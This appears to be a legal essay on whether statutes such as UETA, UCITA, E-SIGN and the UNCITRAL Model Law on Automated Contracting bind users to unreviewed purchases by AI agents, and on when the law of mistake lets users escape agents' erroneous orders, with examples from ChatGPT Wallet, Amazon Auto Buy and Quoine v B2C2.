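# Being bound by what your AI agent did unreviewed: do attribution rules make users supervise?

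## Software agents, binding rules and the question of who checks

A software agent is a program that takes actions for someone, such as placing an order or booking a flight, without a person acting at that moment. Statutes on electronic commerce have long covered such programs, calling them "electronic agents" or "automated systems". Under these statutes, a contract can generally bind the person whose software made it even if nobody looked at what the software did. Older programs mostly did narrow tasks, such as reordering stock when it ran low. Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can choose the product and the seller and sometimes negotiate the price, but they also make mistakes. People who are bound by an agent's mistakes have a reason to check for them, but it is an open question whether that reason is enough to make them check, or check carefully.

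### What agents buy today

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check, and the agent pays without access to the user's card details. The user adds a card once and asks an agent (OpenAI calls its personal agents "dots") to get something. The agent prepares the purchase. Before the payment, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and consents with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the payment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, points out that each consent leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

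OpenAI does not expect that step to last in its present form. The company told reporters that users should eventually be able "to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Users would set limits on spending, categories of goods or a period of time, and approve everything within those limits in advance.

Amazon shoppers can already tell the company's assistant to buy a pair of headphones once they are 30 percent off. Amazon tells customers that when the price reaches the target, the software will complete the purchase with the default payment method. According to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, the shopper confirms the price and ticks a box labeled "Auto Buy", the software then checks the price every 30 minutes, and after the purchase the shopper has 24 hours to cancel before the goods ship. The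 same column gives the example of a shopper who puts garden tools on watch, forgets about them, and finds months later that they are on their way. The agent followed its instructions, but the shopper no longer wanted the tools and was not asked again before the purchase.

Firms are handing larger jobs to agents. Levelpath, a procurement software company, launched a product in October 2026 that it says can run purchasing from the first internal request through to payment, with people overseeing selected decisions (Lagonsin, 2026, *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement*). Lio, a start-up, sells agents that negotiate with suppliers. Its chief executive, Vladimir Keil, said in a podcast interview, summarized in Chinese by 鲍 in *a16z对话*, that no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. He said that at first, on deals of $10,000 or $20,000, the agent drafts a proposal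 for each round and a person confirms it before it goes out. As customers gain confidence, they let the agent negotiate alone, first on purchases of a few thousand dollars and later on purchases of tens or hundreds of thousands.

Vendors have an interest in making all this sound further along than it is. In April 2026 Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Fortune (2026) that agentic commerce had probably produced about as many press releases as transactions. Products have reached many more people since then, but it is still unclear how many purchases agents complete without a person approving each one. OpenAI and Lio both start by requiring a person's consent to every act, but both expect to relax that requirement.

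### The parties, and a word with two meanings

Three parties matter in any such transaction. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for. The counterparty is the other party to the deal, usually a seller. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the agent. In a ChatGPT Wallet purchase, these are the shopper, the shop and OpenAI. The roles can overlap, as when Amazon's assistant buys from Amazon's own stock. The provider is then also the seller and earns money when the order goes through. OpenAI, according to Constantin, takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now.

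Counterparties typically see the order but not the instructions behind it. A seller who receives a request for forty boxes cannot tell whether the user asked for forty or four. Stern and Greenwood make the general point in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that third parties rely on what the agent shows them. Some counterparties would rather not deal with agents at all. In the week of the Wallet launch, United Airlines announced that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon, which runs its own buying agent, had already moved to block Meta's.

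The AI agent is software, and Stern and Greenwood stress that it can neither enter an agreement nor owe anyone money. Lawyers have for centuries used "agent" to mean a person who acts for someone else and owes them loyalty, as a real estate agent does. Stern and Greenwood argue that a provider which operates the software for a customer may be an agent in this legal sense, with the duties that go with it. Providers have noticed this risk, and many write terms that disclaim responsibility for what happens between the user and the seller, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, though a court might refuse to enforce a term that puts all responsibility on the user.

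Card companies also cover some of these purchases. American Express announced in April 2026 that it would cover erroneous purchases by agents registered with it. So the person whose agent made the mistake does not always pay for it. The law distinguishes attribution, which means treating the agent's act as the act of a particular person, from liability, which is what that person then owes. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade law commission, published a model law on automated contracting as a template for national legislation. The model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and expressly leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules.

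An order can therefore legally be the firm's own, and the firm may still be able to get out of it or claim the loss from the provider. A firm is "bound" when the order is its own and it has to go through with it.

### Before, during and after

A user can supervise an agent at three moments, and the products above differ mainly in which of them they offer.

Users can set limits before the agent does anything. Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026 that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and decide when it must ask for approval (Axios, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, 2026). Businesses that trade with each other through agents may also owe each other this kind of care. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for the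 European Law Institute, proposes a clause under which each firm warrants that its system's settings match the parameters in the contract. Setting a limit takes little effort because the user does it once and it applies to every later order. But it stops only the errors that exceed it, so a $500 cap will block a mistaken order for $5,000 but not a $90 order for the wrong size of glove.

ChatGPT Wallet today and Lio's early deployments both rely on a person approving each act as it happens. This can in principle catch an order for the wrong glove, since the person sees the order before it goes out. But someone has to be there for every order, and the agent has to wait for them, which removes much of the reason for having an agent.

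The last chance to check comes after the agent has acted. Amazon's 24 hours are the simplest example of a notice window, a period in which a user can escape or limit a loss by finding and reporting an error. The window helps only users who look at the order while it is open, and the owner of the forgotten garden tools may not. Providers help users check by supplying action logs, which set out what the agent did and why. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that these logs can also help a company show that the user authorized the agent to act. A log that helps a user find an error may therefore later help someone else hold the user to it.

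Auto Buy has a limit before the purchase and a window after it, whereas ChatGPT Wallet has its check in between. It isn't obvious which arrangement is more careful, because much depends on what the person does when the ChatGPT Wallet screen appears.

Approval is a person's recorded consent to an agent's act, whether or not the person examined it. Review means examining the act in a way that could reveal an error and stop or undo it. Both news reports on ChatGPT Wallet describe users as reviewing the items before they approve. No doubt some do, but a fingerprint is evidence only of approval, because it leaves the same record whether or not the user read the items.

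To spot a wrong order on the approval screen, the approver also needs to know what the agent was supposed to buy. In a household this is usually easy, since the approver made the request. In a firm, the request may have come from another department and be based on a price list the approver has never opened.

### A thousand orders a month

A hypothetical firm uses a software agent to place 1,000 purchase orders a month, and 1 percent of them are wrong. Each wrong order costs the firm $400. A person can check an order for $3.

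The numbers are invented and simple, but each stands for something a real purchasing manager would have to estimate. An order is "wrong" if it differs from what the firm wanted, for example because it is for the wrong part or quantity, or duplicates an order already on its way. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner consider defining an unexpected outcome one of the hardest problems in automated contracting, and they offer firms several definitions to choose from. One is based on the limits written into the contract, another on what the parties could reasonably expect, and another on the settings the user chose. For the purchasing firm, an order counts as wrong if someone who knew what was needed would not have placed it.

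The $400 is the firm's loss on a wrong order that it has to keep, minus whatever it can recover by reselling or reusing the goods. The $3 pays for a clerk to compare the order with the original request, whether or not the clerk catches an error. The example leaves open the detection rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer catches, because the evidence on it needs separate treatment.

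Wrong orders are not marked, so the clerk cannot pick out just those to check. Seema Amble, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z who took part in the same interview as Keil, remarked that a system that is right 70 or 80 percent of the time may still leave people rechecking all of its output. The purchasing agent here is far more accurate than that, but the difficulty remains in another form, because nearly every order the clerk opens will be fine.

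If the law binds the firm to every one of these orders, will the firm check them, and will the checks find anything?

The rule could be strict or fault-based. A strict rule holds the firm to the order however careful the firm was. Under a fault-based rule, the firm's position depends on whether it took reasonable care. The argument for expecting a strict rule to produce supervision is that the firm pays for every error it misses, so it has a reason to spend money on catching errors until catching more would cost more than it saves. This argument could fail if bearing the loss doesn't make the firm put more effort into checking, or if more effort doesn't catch more errors.

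If it holds at every step, someone at the firm carefully compares orders with requests and cancels the bad ones. If it fails at the second step, the likely result is rubber-stamping, where the clerk opens each order and approves it without checking it. The firm then pays for some of the clerk's time and gets a record of human consent, but its wrong orders still go out. To outsiders, and perhaps to the manager too, this can look just like careful review.

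The firm may also not check at all. Sometimes this is a failure of the rule, because a manager never thought about checking or assumed that the provider was taking care of it. But a firm that has considered the matter may also decide not to check. If a check costs more than it can be expected to save, a sensible firm will leave the order unchecked and bear the occasional loss. An outsider who sees only that nobody checked cannot tell whether the firm decided not to or neglected to.

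Keil, who is selling the agent, makes an argument of this kind for small purchases. He says large companies never used to negotiate purchases below $50,000 because they lacked the staff, so an agent that bargains imperfectly over one carries almost no risk. This argument holds only where the worst result is the price the company would have paid anyway. An agent that can order the wrong part, or order the right part twice, can leave the company worse off than if it had done nothing. Lio itself varies the checking with the stakes, and always allows for an engineer to step in on long-term supply contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

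## What the statutes say about acts nobody reviewed

Suppose a firm's AI agent orders forty boxes of bearings when the firm needed four, and the seller wants to be paid for forty. The firm may argue that it never agreed to the purchase, since no employee saw the order before it went out. Legislatures addressed this argument around 2000, in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some statutes stop the firm from arguing that a contract is void merely because nobody reviewed it, but leave its other arguments open. A few go further and bind the firm to whatever its agent did.

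### A contract can exist though nobody looked

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for states to enact. Nearly every state has enacted UETA. The commissioners wanted to remove rules that hindered electronic business, such as requirements for ink and paper. They warned in a prefatory note that UETA is not a general contracting statute.

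UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one "without review or action by an individual". The commissioners had fairly simple programs in mind. In their example, a carmaker's computer sends an order to a supplier when the information it receives falls within preset parameters. UETA treats the deal as an automated transaction whether the supplier's computer confirms the order or an employee reviews and accepts it, even though only the carmaker's side is automated in the second case.

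Under Section 9, a purchase order is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". That phrase does not mention software, but in the official comment the commissioners count an electronic agent's actions as the person's own because the agent is the person's "tool". They give three examples of orders that belong to the person: one the person types, one an employee types with authority, and one the person's computer issues after receiving certain inventory data. The last is very close to the purchasing firm's case.

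According to the comment, people answer for the results of the tools they use because a tool has no will of its own. Such comments are not part of the enacted text, but courts often rely on them. In a short passage on artificial intelligence, the commissioners assumed that programs could act only within their preset instructions, but thought it conceivable that later agents would act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then, they wrote, read the definition to include the new capabilities. A court could therefore easily classify an agent built on a language model as an "electronic agent". The comment does not address the harder question of whether the tool argument is as convincing for a program whose choices nobody specified.

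Under a separate subsection of section 9, the effect of an attributed order depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law, so attribution alone does not settle what the buyer owes. The seller must also show that the order came from the buyer. The seller can do this with a security procedure, such as a code or a call back to the buyer, and the commissioners note that a seller may need one to answer a claim that a hacker sent the order. Neither rule helps a buyer whose own agent ordered the wrong quantity.

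Under Section 14, a contract "may be formed" by two electronic agents even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did or the terms they reached. An agent and a human being can also form one. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts the section in almost the same words. The commissioners explain in their comment that the section defeats any claim that a contract fails because no human intended it when it was formed, since the intention comes from programming and using the machine. They left the law of mistake and the ordinary rules on forming contracts unchanged as far as they could.

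The firm with forty boxes therefore cannot win by proving that nobody there decided to buy them. It can still argue that the seller never accepted the order, or that the law of mistake releases it from the contract. It may well lose those arguments too, but under ordinary contract law. Section 14 removes only the objection that nobody reviewed the purchase.

In UETA's prefatory note, the commissioners wrote that machines' actions "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a person reviewed the transaction. But no section contains those words, and in the same note the commissioners list attribution and mistake among the subjects they leave to other law. The sections are the safer guide because legislatures enacted them.

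Some readers at the time thought the sections were already too harsh. Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, compared the draft statutes and objected that section 9 makes no allowance for an agent that does something its user neither foresaw nor authorized. On Kerr's reading, the user would be liable even when the agent malfunctioned. That probably overstates section 9, because the commissioners leave an agent's own errors to the general law of mistake. But Kerr was right that the section has no exception for unexpected acts, so a user who wants to avoid being bound by one has to rely on another rule.

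Kerr preferred to borrow from the law of agency, where it matters whether someone acted within their authority. Under such a rule, a spending cap could affect what the user is bound to, as well as what the agent can buy. Kerr also predicted that merchants would hesitate to use autonomous agents at all if the agents had unlimited power to bind them. Merchants might then avoid agents instead of watching them more closely, a result the statutes' drafters would presumably have regretted, since they were trying to encourage electronic commerce.

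### What changes if someone does look

In a ChatGPT Wallet purchase, the user approves the order with a face or fingerprint scan. This may take the purchase out of the rules on unreviewed acts, because UETA defines both the electronic agent and the automated transaction by the absence of review. The user is still bound, however. UETA treats a process as an electronic signature if a person adopts it with the intent to sign, and the commissioners give clicking "I agree" on a web page as an example. A fingerprint given under a list of items and a total seems an even clearer case. The order is then the user's own act, so the seller doesn't need to argue that the agent was the user's tool.

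So UETA attributes the order to the user whether or not anyone reviewed it. The legal route differs between the two cases, and a signature may make the seller's proof easier, but any dispute starts from that attribution. A signature requires intent to sign, but the signer need not have read the screen. A shopper who approves without looking can have that intent as much as one who checks every line.

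Under the U.S. Code's definition, an electronic agent acts without review by an individual "at the time of the action or response". A firm that sets limits for its agent on Monday and reads the log on Friday is therefore still using an electronic agent on Wednesday. Both steps are real supervision, but the firm has the same status as a competitor that does nothing.

### Statutes that bind the user outright

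In 1999 the same commissioners approved another draft, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which is much blunter on this point. Virginia enacted it in 2000, and section 107(d) of the uniform text appears in the Code of Virginia's *Legal recognition of electronic record and authentication; use of electronic agents* (2000). Under this section, a person who uses an electronic agent "that he has selected" to make an agreement "is bound by the operations of the electronic agent", whether or not anybody knew what the agent was doing or checked it. The Maryland Code has the same rule.

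Under UETA a contract may be formed without review, whereas under UCITA the user is bound. If a firm's agent takes forty software licenses instead of four, UCITA therefore supports the seller's claim that the firm is bound to all forty. The Maryland Code's *Determining attribution* (2013) requires whoever relies on attribution to establish it, so the seller must prove that the agent was the firm's. The rule is still strict in the sense used here, because the seller does not have to prove that the firm was careless, and proof of its own care does not help the firm under section 107(d).

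If a provider passes the job to another company's agent without telling anyone, the user might argue that it never "selected" that agent. A user who chose an agent and then stopped watching it can't make that argument.

Even this rule has an exception. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), a court may grant relief if the electronic agents' operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". Kerr welcomed the idea in the draft but complained that it did not define "electronic mistake", and Virginia's list of 66 definitions still does not include the term. A court grants this relief after the event, based on what went wrong with the operations. The provision does not mention whether the user had been checking the agent's work.

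UCITA also covers far fewer transactions than its wording suggests. The Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000) applies to agreements to create, modify, transfer or license software, data and similar information. Electronic communication alone does not bring a deal under the act, so it does not cover an agent's order for bearings or garden tools. Those orders come under Virginia's version of UETA, which keeps the milder words "may be formed" in the Code of Virginia's *Automated transactions*.

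A single purchase can involve both. FindLaw's *Maryland Adopts Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* gives the example of a mail-order computer that comes with another company's software. General sales law governs the computer, and UCITA governs the software. If an agent ordered that computer by mistake, the Maryland buyer could face the outright rule for the software and the milder one for the hardware.

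EFF's *Contracts*, a guide from a digital-rights group, lists only Virginia and Maryland as having adopted UCITA by October 2003, two months after the commissioners stopped promoting it. The low adoption is poor evidence of what legislatures thought of section 107(d), though. The commissioners designed UCITA to make the standard licenses that come with software enforceable, and a legislature could reject it for that reason without considering electronic agents.

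Connecticut did put almost the same sentence into its law on leases. Under the Connecticut General Statutes' *Contract formation; electronic agents*, a person who uses an electronic agent for an agreement "is bound by the operations of the electronic agent" even if nobody knew of or reviewed them. Connecticut left out the words about selecting the agent, so the argument from "selected" can't be made there. It also leaves to another section the question of whether two agents have formed a lease.

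As these texts are written, a Connecticut firm is worse off if its agent leases the wrong forklift than if the agent buys the wrong one. It is hard to think of a reason for this difference, which may only reflect which draft the legislature worked from.

### The federal condition and Uganda's exception

Congress passed the E-SIGN Act, the federal statute on electronic signatures, in 2000. It bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Like section 14 of UETA, this rule removes an objection to enforcement, but it also states a condition in the same sentence, which section 14 does not.

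E-SIGN does not explain when an action meets the condition. According to the U.S. Code (2011), it leaves other law on people's rights and obligations unchanged, except for requirements that something be written, signed or on paper. The answer therefore depends on other law, usually state law. Under section 9 of UETA, the question is whether the order was the act of the person, and the commissioners add that they have not changed the existing rules on attribution. That leaves lawyers with the comment about tools and the courts' interpretation of it.

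The order for the forty boxes is easy to attribute to the firm, because the firm set up the agent to place orders and the agent placed one. Attribution is harder if an outsider took over the agent, or if a provider ran it for several customers and charged the order to the wrong one. A seller who cannot show attribution in such a case cannot rely on E-SIGN. Even then, the dispute is about whose agent it was or who controlled it. Attribution does not depend on whether an employee looked at the order, though that could serve as evidence on either question.

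Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) comes closer to making review matter. It binds a party that contracts through an electronic agent to the resulting terms, whether or not that party reviewed them or the agent's actions. This rule is as direct as UCITA's and is not limited to software and data. But a party "interacting with an electronic agent" is not bound by the terms unless a person representing it could have reviewed them before the contract was formed.

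The exception protects a customer who deals with a seller's software and never gets a chance to see the terms. It depends only on whether the customer could have reviewed them, so a customer who could have read the terms but didn't is in the same position as one who did. The Act also has a provision on errors by the other side's agent, which belongs with the rules on mistake.

The rules are less clear when both sides use agents, because the purchasing firm is then using one agent and, through it, interacting with another. The rule that binds users is expressly subject to the exception, so the firm could argue that it is not bound unless one of its people had an opportunity to review the terms first. If a court accepted that argument, a firm whose agent deals in milliseconds might not be bound, while a firm whose agent paused for review would be bound even if nobody reviewed the terms. The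 drafters may not have intended to reward firms for making review impossible, as this reading would, but the text allows it.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting is the newest contract text. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December.

Article 5 has the same effect as UETA's section 14. A court may not deny a contract validity "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it. The same rule covers individual actions, including some taken after the contract is formed. UNCITRAL's guide to the text gives the example of an automated system that rejects a claim under an insurance policy. The rule excludes only that "sole ground", so article 5 does not validate a step taken by a machine if the contract requires a human to take it.

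Article 7 starts its rules on attribution with the parties' own agreement: if a buyer and a supplier have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something is, that procedure governs between them. They could presumably agree that an order above $10,000 counts as the buyer's only once a named employee has confirmed it. Review would then affect whether the order counts as the buyer's, because the buyer had bargained for that term. A large purchaser may be able to get such a term from its suppliers, but a person buying headphones cannot.

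Where there is no agreed procedure, the fallback rule looks to the person who uses the system, who is not always easy to identify when one company builds it, another runs it and a third gives it instructions. UNCITRAL says the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself;
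- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- the customs of the trade and the parties' own past practice.

For the purchasing firm, nearly all of these lead to the same answer. Amazon's Auto Buy is less clear, since Amazon runs the software and profits from the sale, while the shopper chooses the item, sets the price and receives the goods. The shopper probably has the stronger link to any particular purchase. Consumer law could still override the result, because the Model Law gives way to mandatory consumer rules.

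The list has no factor for whether the user was watching. UNCITRAL adds that the person need not have known about the individual operations the system carried out, and that nobody has to inquire into the person's actual state of mind. For the same reason, a surprising result does not defeat attribution. Article 7 links an action to a person so that it does not belong to the machine. If surprise broke that link, the order for forty boxes would belong to nobody. This would happen often, because the Model Law expressly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input. A user who did not expect the result may have a good argument under the law of mistake, or under the optional article 8 on unexpected actions, but that argument concerns the consequences of the order, not whose order it was.

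During the drafting, delegates considered a rule on how to establish what a user intended or knew when a machine acted. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which it was used. The delegates dropped the idea because legal systems differ too much on this, and left the question to judges. A judge might therefore consider how closely a user supervised an agent, but the text does not require it.

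The Model Law avoids the puzzle that UETA creates for approved purchases by defining an automated system to include a computer system that can act without the "necessary" review of a human being. UNCITRAL included the word "necessary" so that human oversight alone would not take a system outside the definition. A firm is therefore using an automated system whether it checks every order or none, and the fallback rule applies equally in both cases.

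### Harm outside contracts

All of these provisions concern deals, but agents can also injure people who never dealt with the user. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. Much like the comment about tools, the rule prevents people from avoiding responsibility by blaming the software.

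AB 316 leaves other defenses in place, however, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. It also creates no new claim, so an injured person who sues for negligence still has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A company that reviewed its agent's work sensibly can offer that review as evidence of care, even though it cannot blame the agent.

The contract texts offer no equivalent to a buyer who checked an order just as sensibly and missed the error. Under most of them, whether anyone reviewed the order doesn't affect whether it is attributed to the buyer. So if these rules lead users to supervise their agents, it must be because users want to avoid the loss, since the rules give them almost no legal benefit for checking itself.

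| Text | Effect when nobody reviewed the act | Does review change the user's position? |
|---|---|---|
| UETA, sections 9 and 14 | The act is the user's and a contract may exist; other law decides the rest | No |
| UCITA 107(d), in the Code of Virginia and Maryland Code | The user is bound, in software and data deals only | No, though a court may relieve an "electronic mistake" |
| Connecticut General Statutes, on leases | The user is bound | No |
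| E-SIGN, in the U.S. Code | The contract stands if the agent's act is legally attributable to the user | No, except as evidence of attribution |
| Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* | The user is bound, subject to an exception | Actual review does not; the chance to review protects a party dealing with an agent |
| UNCITRAL Model Law, articles 5 and 7 | The contract is not invalid for that reason alone; the act belongs to whoever used the system | No, unless the parties agreed on a procedure that requires it |
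| California's AB 316, on harm | The user cannot blame the AI's autonomy | It can, where the claim depends on lack of care |

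## When a user can escape an agent's mistake

Even when a mistaken order for forty boxes of bearings counts as the firm's own, the firm may be able to get out of the contract. Some rules that allow this depend on what the seller knew or how the seller's software worked, and others depend on what the firm could have expected of its agent. Whether anyone at the firm was checking the agent matters little.

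### A slip on someone else's system

Section 10(2) of UETA covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Suppose a shopper on a store's website types 1,000 instead of 100. The shopper can avoid the order if the store's software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. When they learn of the error, they must promptly tell the store about it and say that they did not intend to be bound. They must also take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or destroy it if the store tells them to. If they have used it or benefited from it, they cannot avoid the order.

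This last condition can rule out even users who act promptly. In its official comment, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws pointed out that a buyer of information benefits merely by having had access to it. Someone who buys a market report by mistake therefore can't use section 10(2), even if they delete the report at once. Nor can someone who receives something whose value changes before they can return it.

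A store can prevent shoppers from relying on section 10(2) by adding one screen. The commissioners wrote that the section gives whoever runs the agent an incentive to build in safeguards, such as a "confirmation screen" that repeats the order before it goes out. The software could also send the order back and wait for the shopper to accept it again. If the store offers either, the shopper has to rely on other law, even after clicking through without reading, because the section requires only an opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The store cannot get the same result with a clause in its terms, since section 10(4) bars any agreement to vary the rule.

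The rule therefore gives the seller an incentive to build the screen, because doing so makes its contracts harder to escape. The buyer's care before the error does not matter. It is also unclear whether firms can use the rule, because it protects an "individual", and UETA has a separate word, "person", that includes companies. An employee who mistypes an order for an employer is an individual, but section 10(2) does not settle whether the employer can avoid the order.

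### Does the rule cover the user's own agent?

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section more widely, as allowing individuals to avoid purchases that a shopping agent made for them if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. It tells providers to take the risk seriously and use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size. If this reading is right, users who hand their shopping over completely would have a good deal of protection against their agents' errors.

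The section's wording weighs against letting a user escape an agent's mistake. It applies only to an individual's own error, and only if the individual was using "the electronic agent of another person" at the time. When a shopper's own agent orders the wrong gloves, the shopper has made no error and was not dealing with the store's software.

UETA's drafters distinguished individuals from electronic agents, as the separate rules in section 14 show, and this weighs against the wider reading. The argument for that reading is that UETA treats an electronic agent's acts as those of the person using it, so perhaps the agent's error is also the individual's error. But the commissioners wrote that section 10(2) applies only to errors made by individuals. They called an electronic agent's error a "system error" and left it mainly to the general law of mistake. They were probably thinking of the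 store's agent, but their reasoning gives no basis for treating the shopper's agent differently. UNCITRAL makes a similar distinction. An article of its earlier convention on electronic communications covers keystroke errors on a website, while a separate rule covers surprising output from an automated system.

The wider reading fits one kind of purchase, where the seller runs the assistant. If a shopper using Amazon's assistant to buy from Amazon's own stock enters a target price of $300 instead of $30, the shopper has made the error themselves while dealing with the seller's software. Section 10(2) could apply, although the price confirmation and the 24-hour cancellation window probably count as an opportunity to correct the error. In a ChatGPT Wallet purchase from an unrelated shop, the shopper's error would be in an instruction to OpenAI's software, and it would be odd for the shop to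 lose the sale because OpenAI had not provided a screen for correcting it.

A user whose own agent orders the wrong thing should therefore not count on section 10(2). The Forum's advice to providers is still sensible, because a prompt is easy to add and removes the argument that the section applies.

### A check that both sides agreed to

Section 10(1) gets less attention, but it is the only part of UETA that can let a party out of a contract because that party carried out a check. It applies when two parties have agreed to use a security procedure to detect errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party may avoid the erroneous message, provided the other would have detected the error by following it too. The procedure can be a callback or an acknowledgment. According to the commissioners, the rule covers machine errors as well as human ones.

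Suppose the purchasing firm and its supplier agree that the supplier will send back any order above ten boxes and wait for the firm to confirm it. The firm's agent orders forty, and the supplier ships them without asking. The firm can avoid the order, because the supplier would have discovered the error by following the procedure.

The result changes if the supplier does ask, but the firm has set its software to answer yes to everything. The firm has then skipped its half of the procedure. The commissioners thought that such a party could most easily have avoided the problem and should bear the risk. The case is harder if a clerk confirms the order without reading it, because the firm has formally followed the procedure and still missed the error.

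The supplier would probably fail if it argued that section 10 covers only errors in transmission, and not the agent's earlier mistake in choosing the quantity. The comment's example of an error is a buyer who types 1,000 but means 100, and that error also occurs before the message is sent.

### The general law of mistake

Most agent errors will fall outside both rules. Under section 10(3), other law then applies, including the ordinary law of mistake. American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors.

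Under section 153 of the Restatement, a party who was mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract may avoid it if the mistake makes the exchange materially worse for them and they did not bear the risk of the mistake. They must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it.

The firm with forty boxes has a better chance of arguing that the seller had reason to know of the mistake than of arguing unconscionability. A supplier who has shipped the firm four boxes a month for three years has some reason to suspect an error in an order for forty, though a supplier who has never dealt with the firm does not. Unconscionability is hard to show for ordinary purchases. If a firm loses $400 on the wrong part, a court is unlikely to find it unconscionable to hold the firm to the deal.

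The firm also has to identify a mistake. The Restatement defines a mistake as a belief that does not match the facts, and software has no beliefs that the law recognizes, so someone at the firm must have held the mistaken belief. A purchasing manager who assumed the agent was ordering four boxes had such a belief. If nobody knew the agent was ordering bearings that day, the firm would have to rely on a standing belief that the agent orders what the firm needs. The seller could answer that this was a prediction about the software, and a bad prediction does not count as a mistake.

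Under Section 154, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the agreement places it on them or if a court does so because that is reasonable in the circumstances. A party also bears it if they know, when making the contract, that they have only limited knowledge of the relevant facts but treat that knowledge as sufficient.

This rule about limited knowledge is a serious problem for people who use agents. A firm that lets software place 1,000 orders a month knows that it doesn't know what is in them, and has chosen to go ahead anyway. A seller could argue that the firm took the risk that section 154 describes. The argument is strongest against a firm that measured its agent's error rate, calculated that checks cost too much, and stopped checking.

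The firm can reply that section 154 covers a party who knows it is missing a particular fact, not one who is only generally aware that things go wrong. Every business knows that its clerks mistype, yet courts have released contractors from bids that contained clerical errors. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 when the price should have been $37,995. Nobody at the dealership had checked a proof. The California Supreme Court still released the dealer from the sale, applying the rule in section 157 of the Restatement that failing to discover the facts does not bar relief unless the party also fell short of good faith and fair dealing.

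The dealer left a job to someone else and did not check the result, which is close to what a user of an agent does. But the dealer presumably had no reason to expect one advertisement in a hundred to be wrong. A firm that knows its agent's error rate is in a weaker position. Under these rules, a firm that simply neglects to check may have a stronger case than one that deliberately decides not to.

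Sellers can also protect themselves by contract. Section 10(4) of UETA prevents the parties from excluding the law of mistake. But that law allows them to agree on who bears a risk, so a seller's clause making the buyer bear the risk of agent errors may well be effective.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to automated trades in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through an algorithm. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its system, and the exchange stopped receiving prices from outside markets. The list of open offers nearly emptied. The exchange's software then treated some customers who had borrowed ether as short of collateral and automatically bought ether at the best available price to close their positions.

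That price was B2C2's offer to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid roughly 250 times what the ether was worth. B2C2's programmer had chosen the figure in advance, as a fallback for times when there were too few offers to calculate a price. Quoine found the trades the next day and reversed them, although its terms made completed trades irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades resulted from a mistake and should not stand.

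Quoine's argument depended on what B2C2 knew about the mistake, but B2C2 traded through a program. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew, from the writing of the program up to the time of the trades. The program was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output), so its behavior reflected choices the programmer had already made. The judges asked whether the programmer had realized that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such a price, and had set out to profit from that. They found that the programmer had not, and B2C2 won the contract claim.

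Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Mance thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The choice of test matters more when the seller also uses an agent. TinyFish, a company that sells AI agents for the web, points out that the court expressly based its reasoning on deterministic programs. A seller's agent built on a language model might accept an order for forty boxes, or agree to an absurd price, without anyone having considered the case beforehand, so perhaps no one on the seller's side knew of the mistake. If the defense requires that someone knew, it fails however strange the deal is. Mance's test would still work, because it relies on a hypothetical person who looks at the result.

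### Surprise as a defense

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting includes an optional rule, Article 8, for unexpected actions by automated systems. Its underlying principle is that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Because "should have known" is enough, a buyer would not need to show that a programmer foresaw the error.

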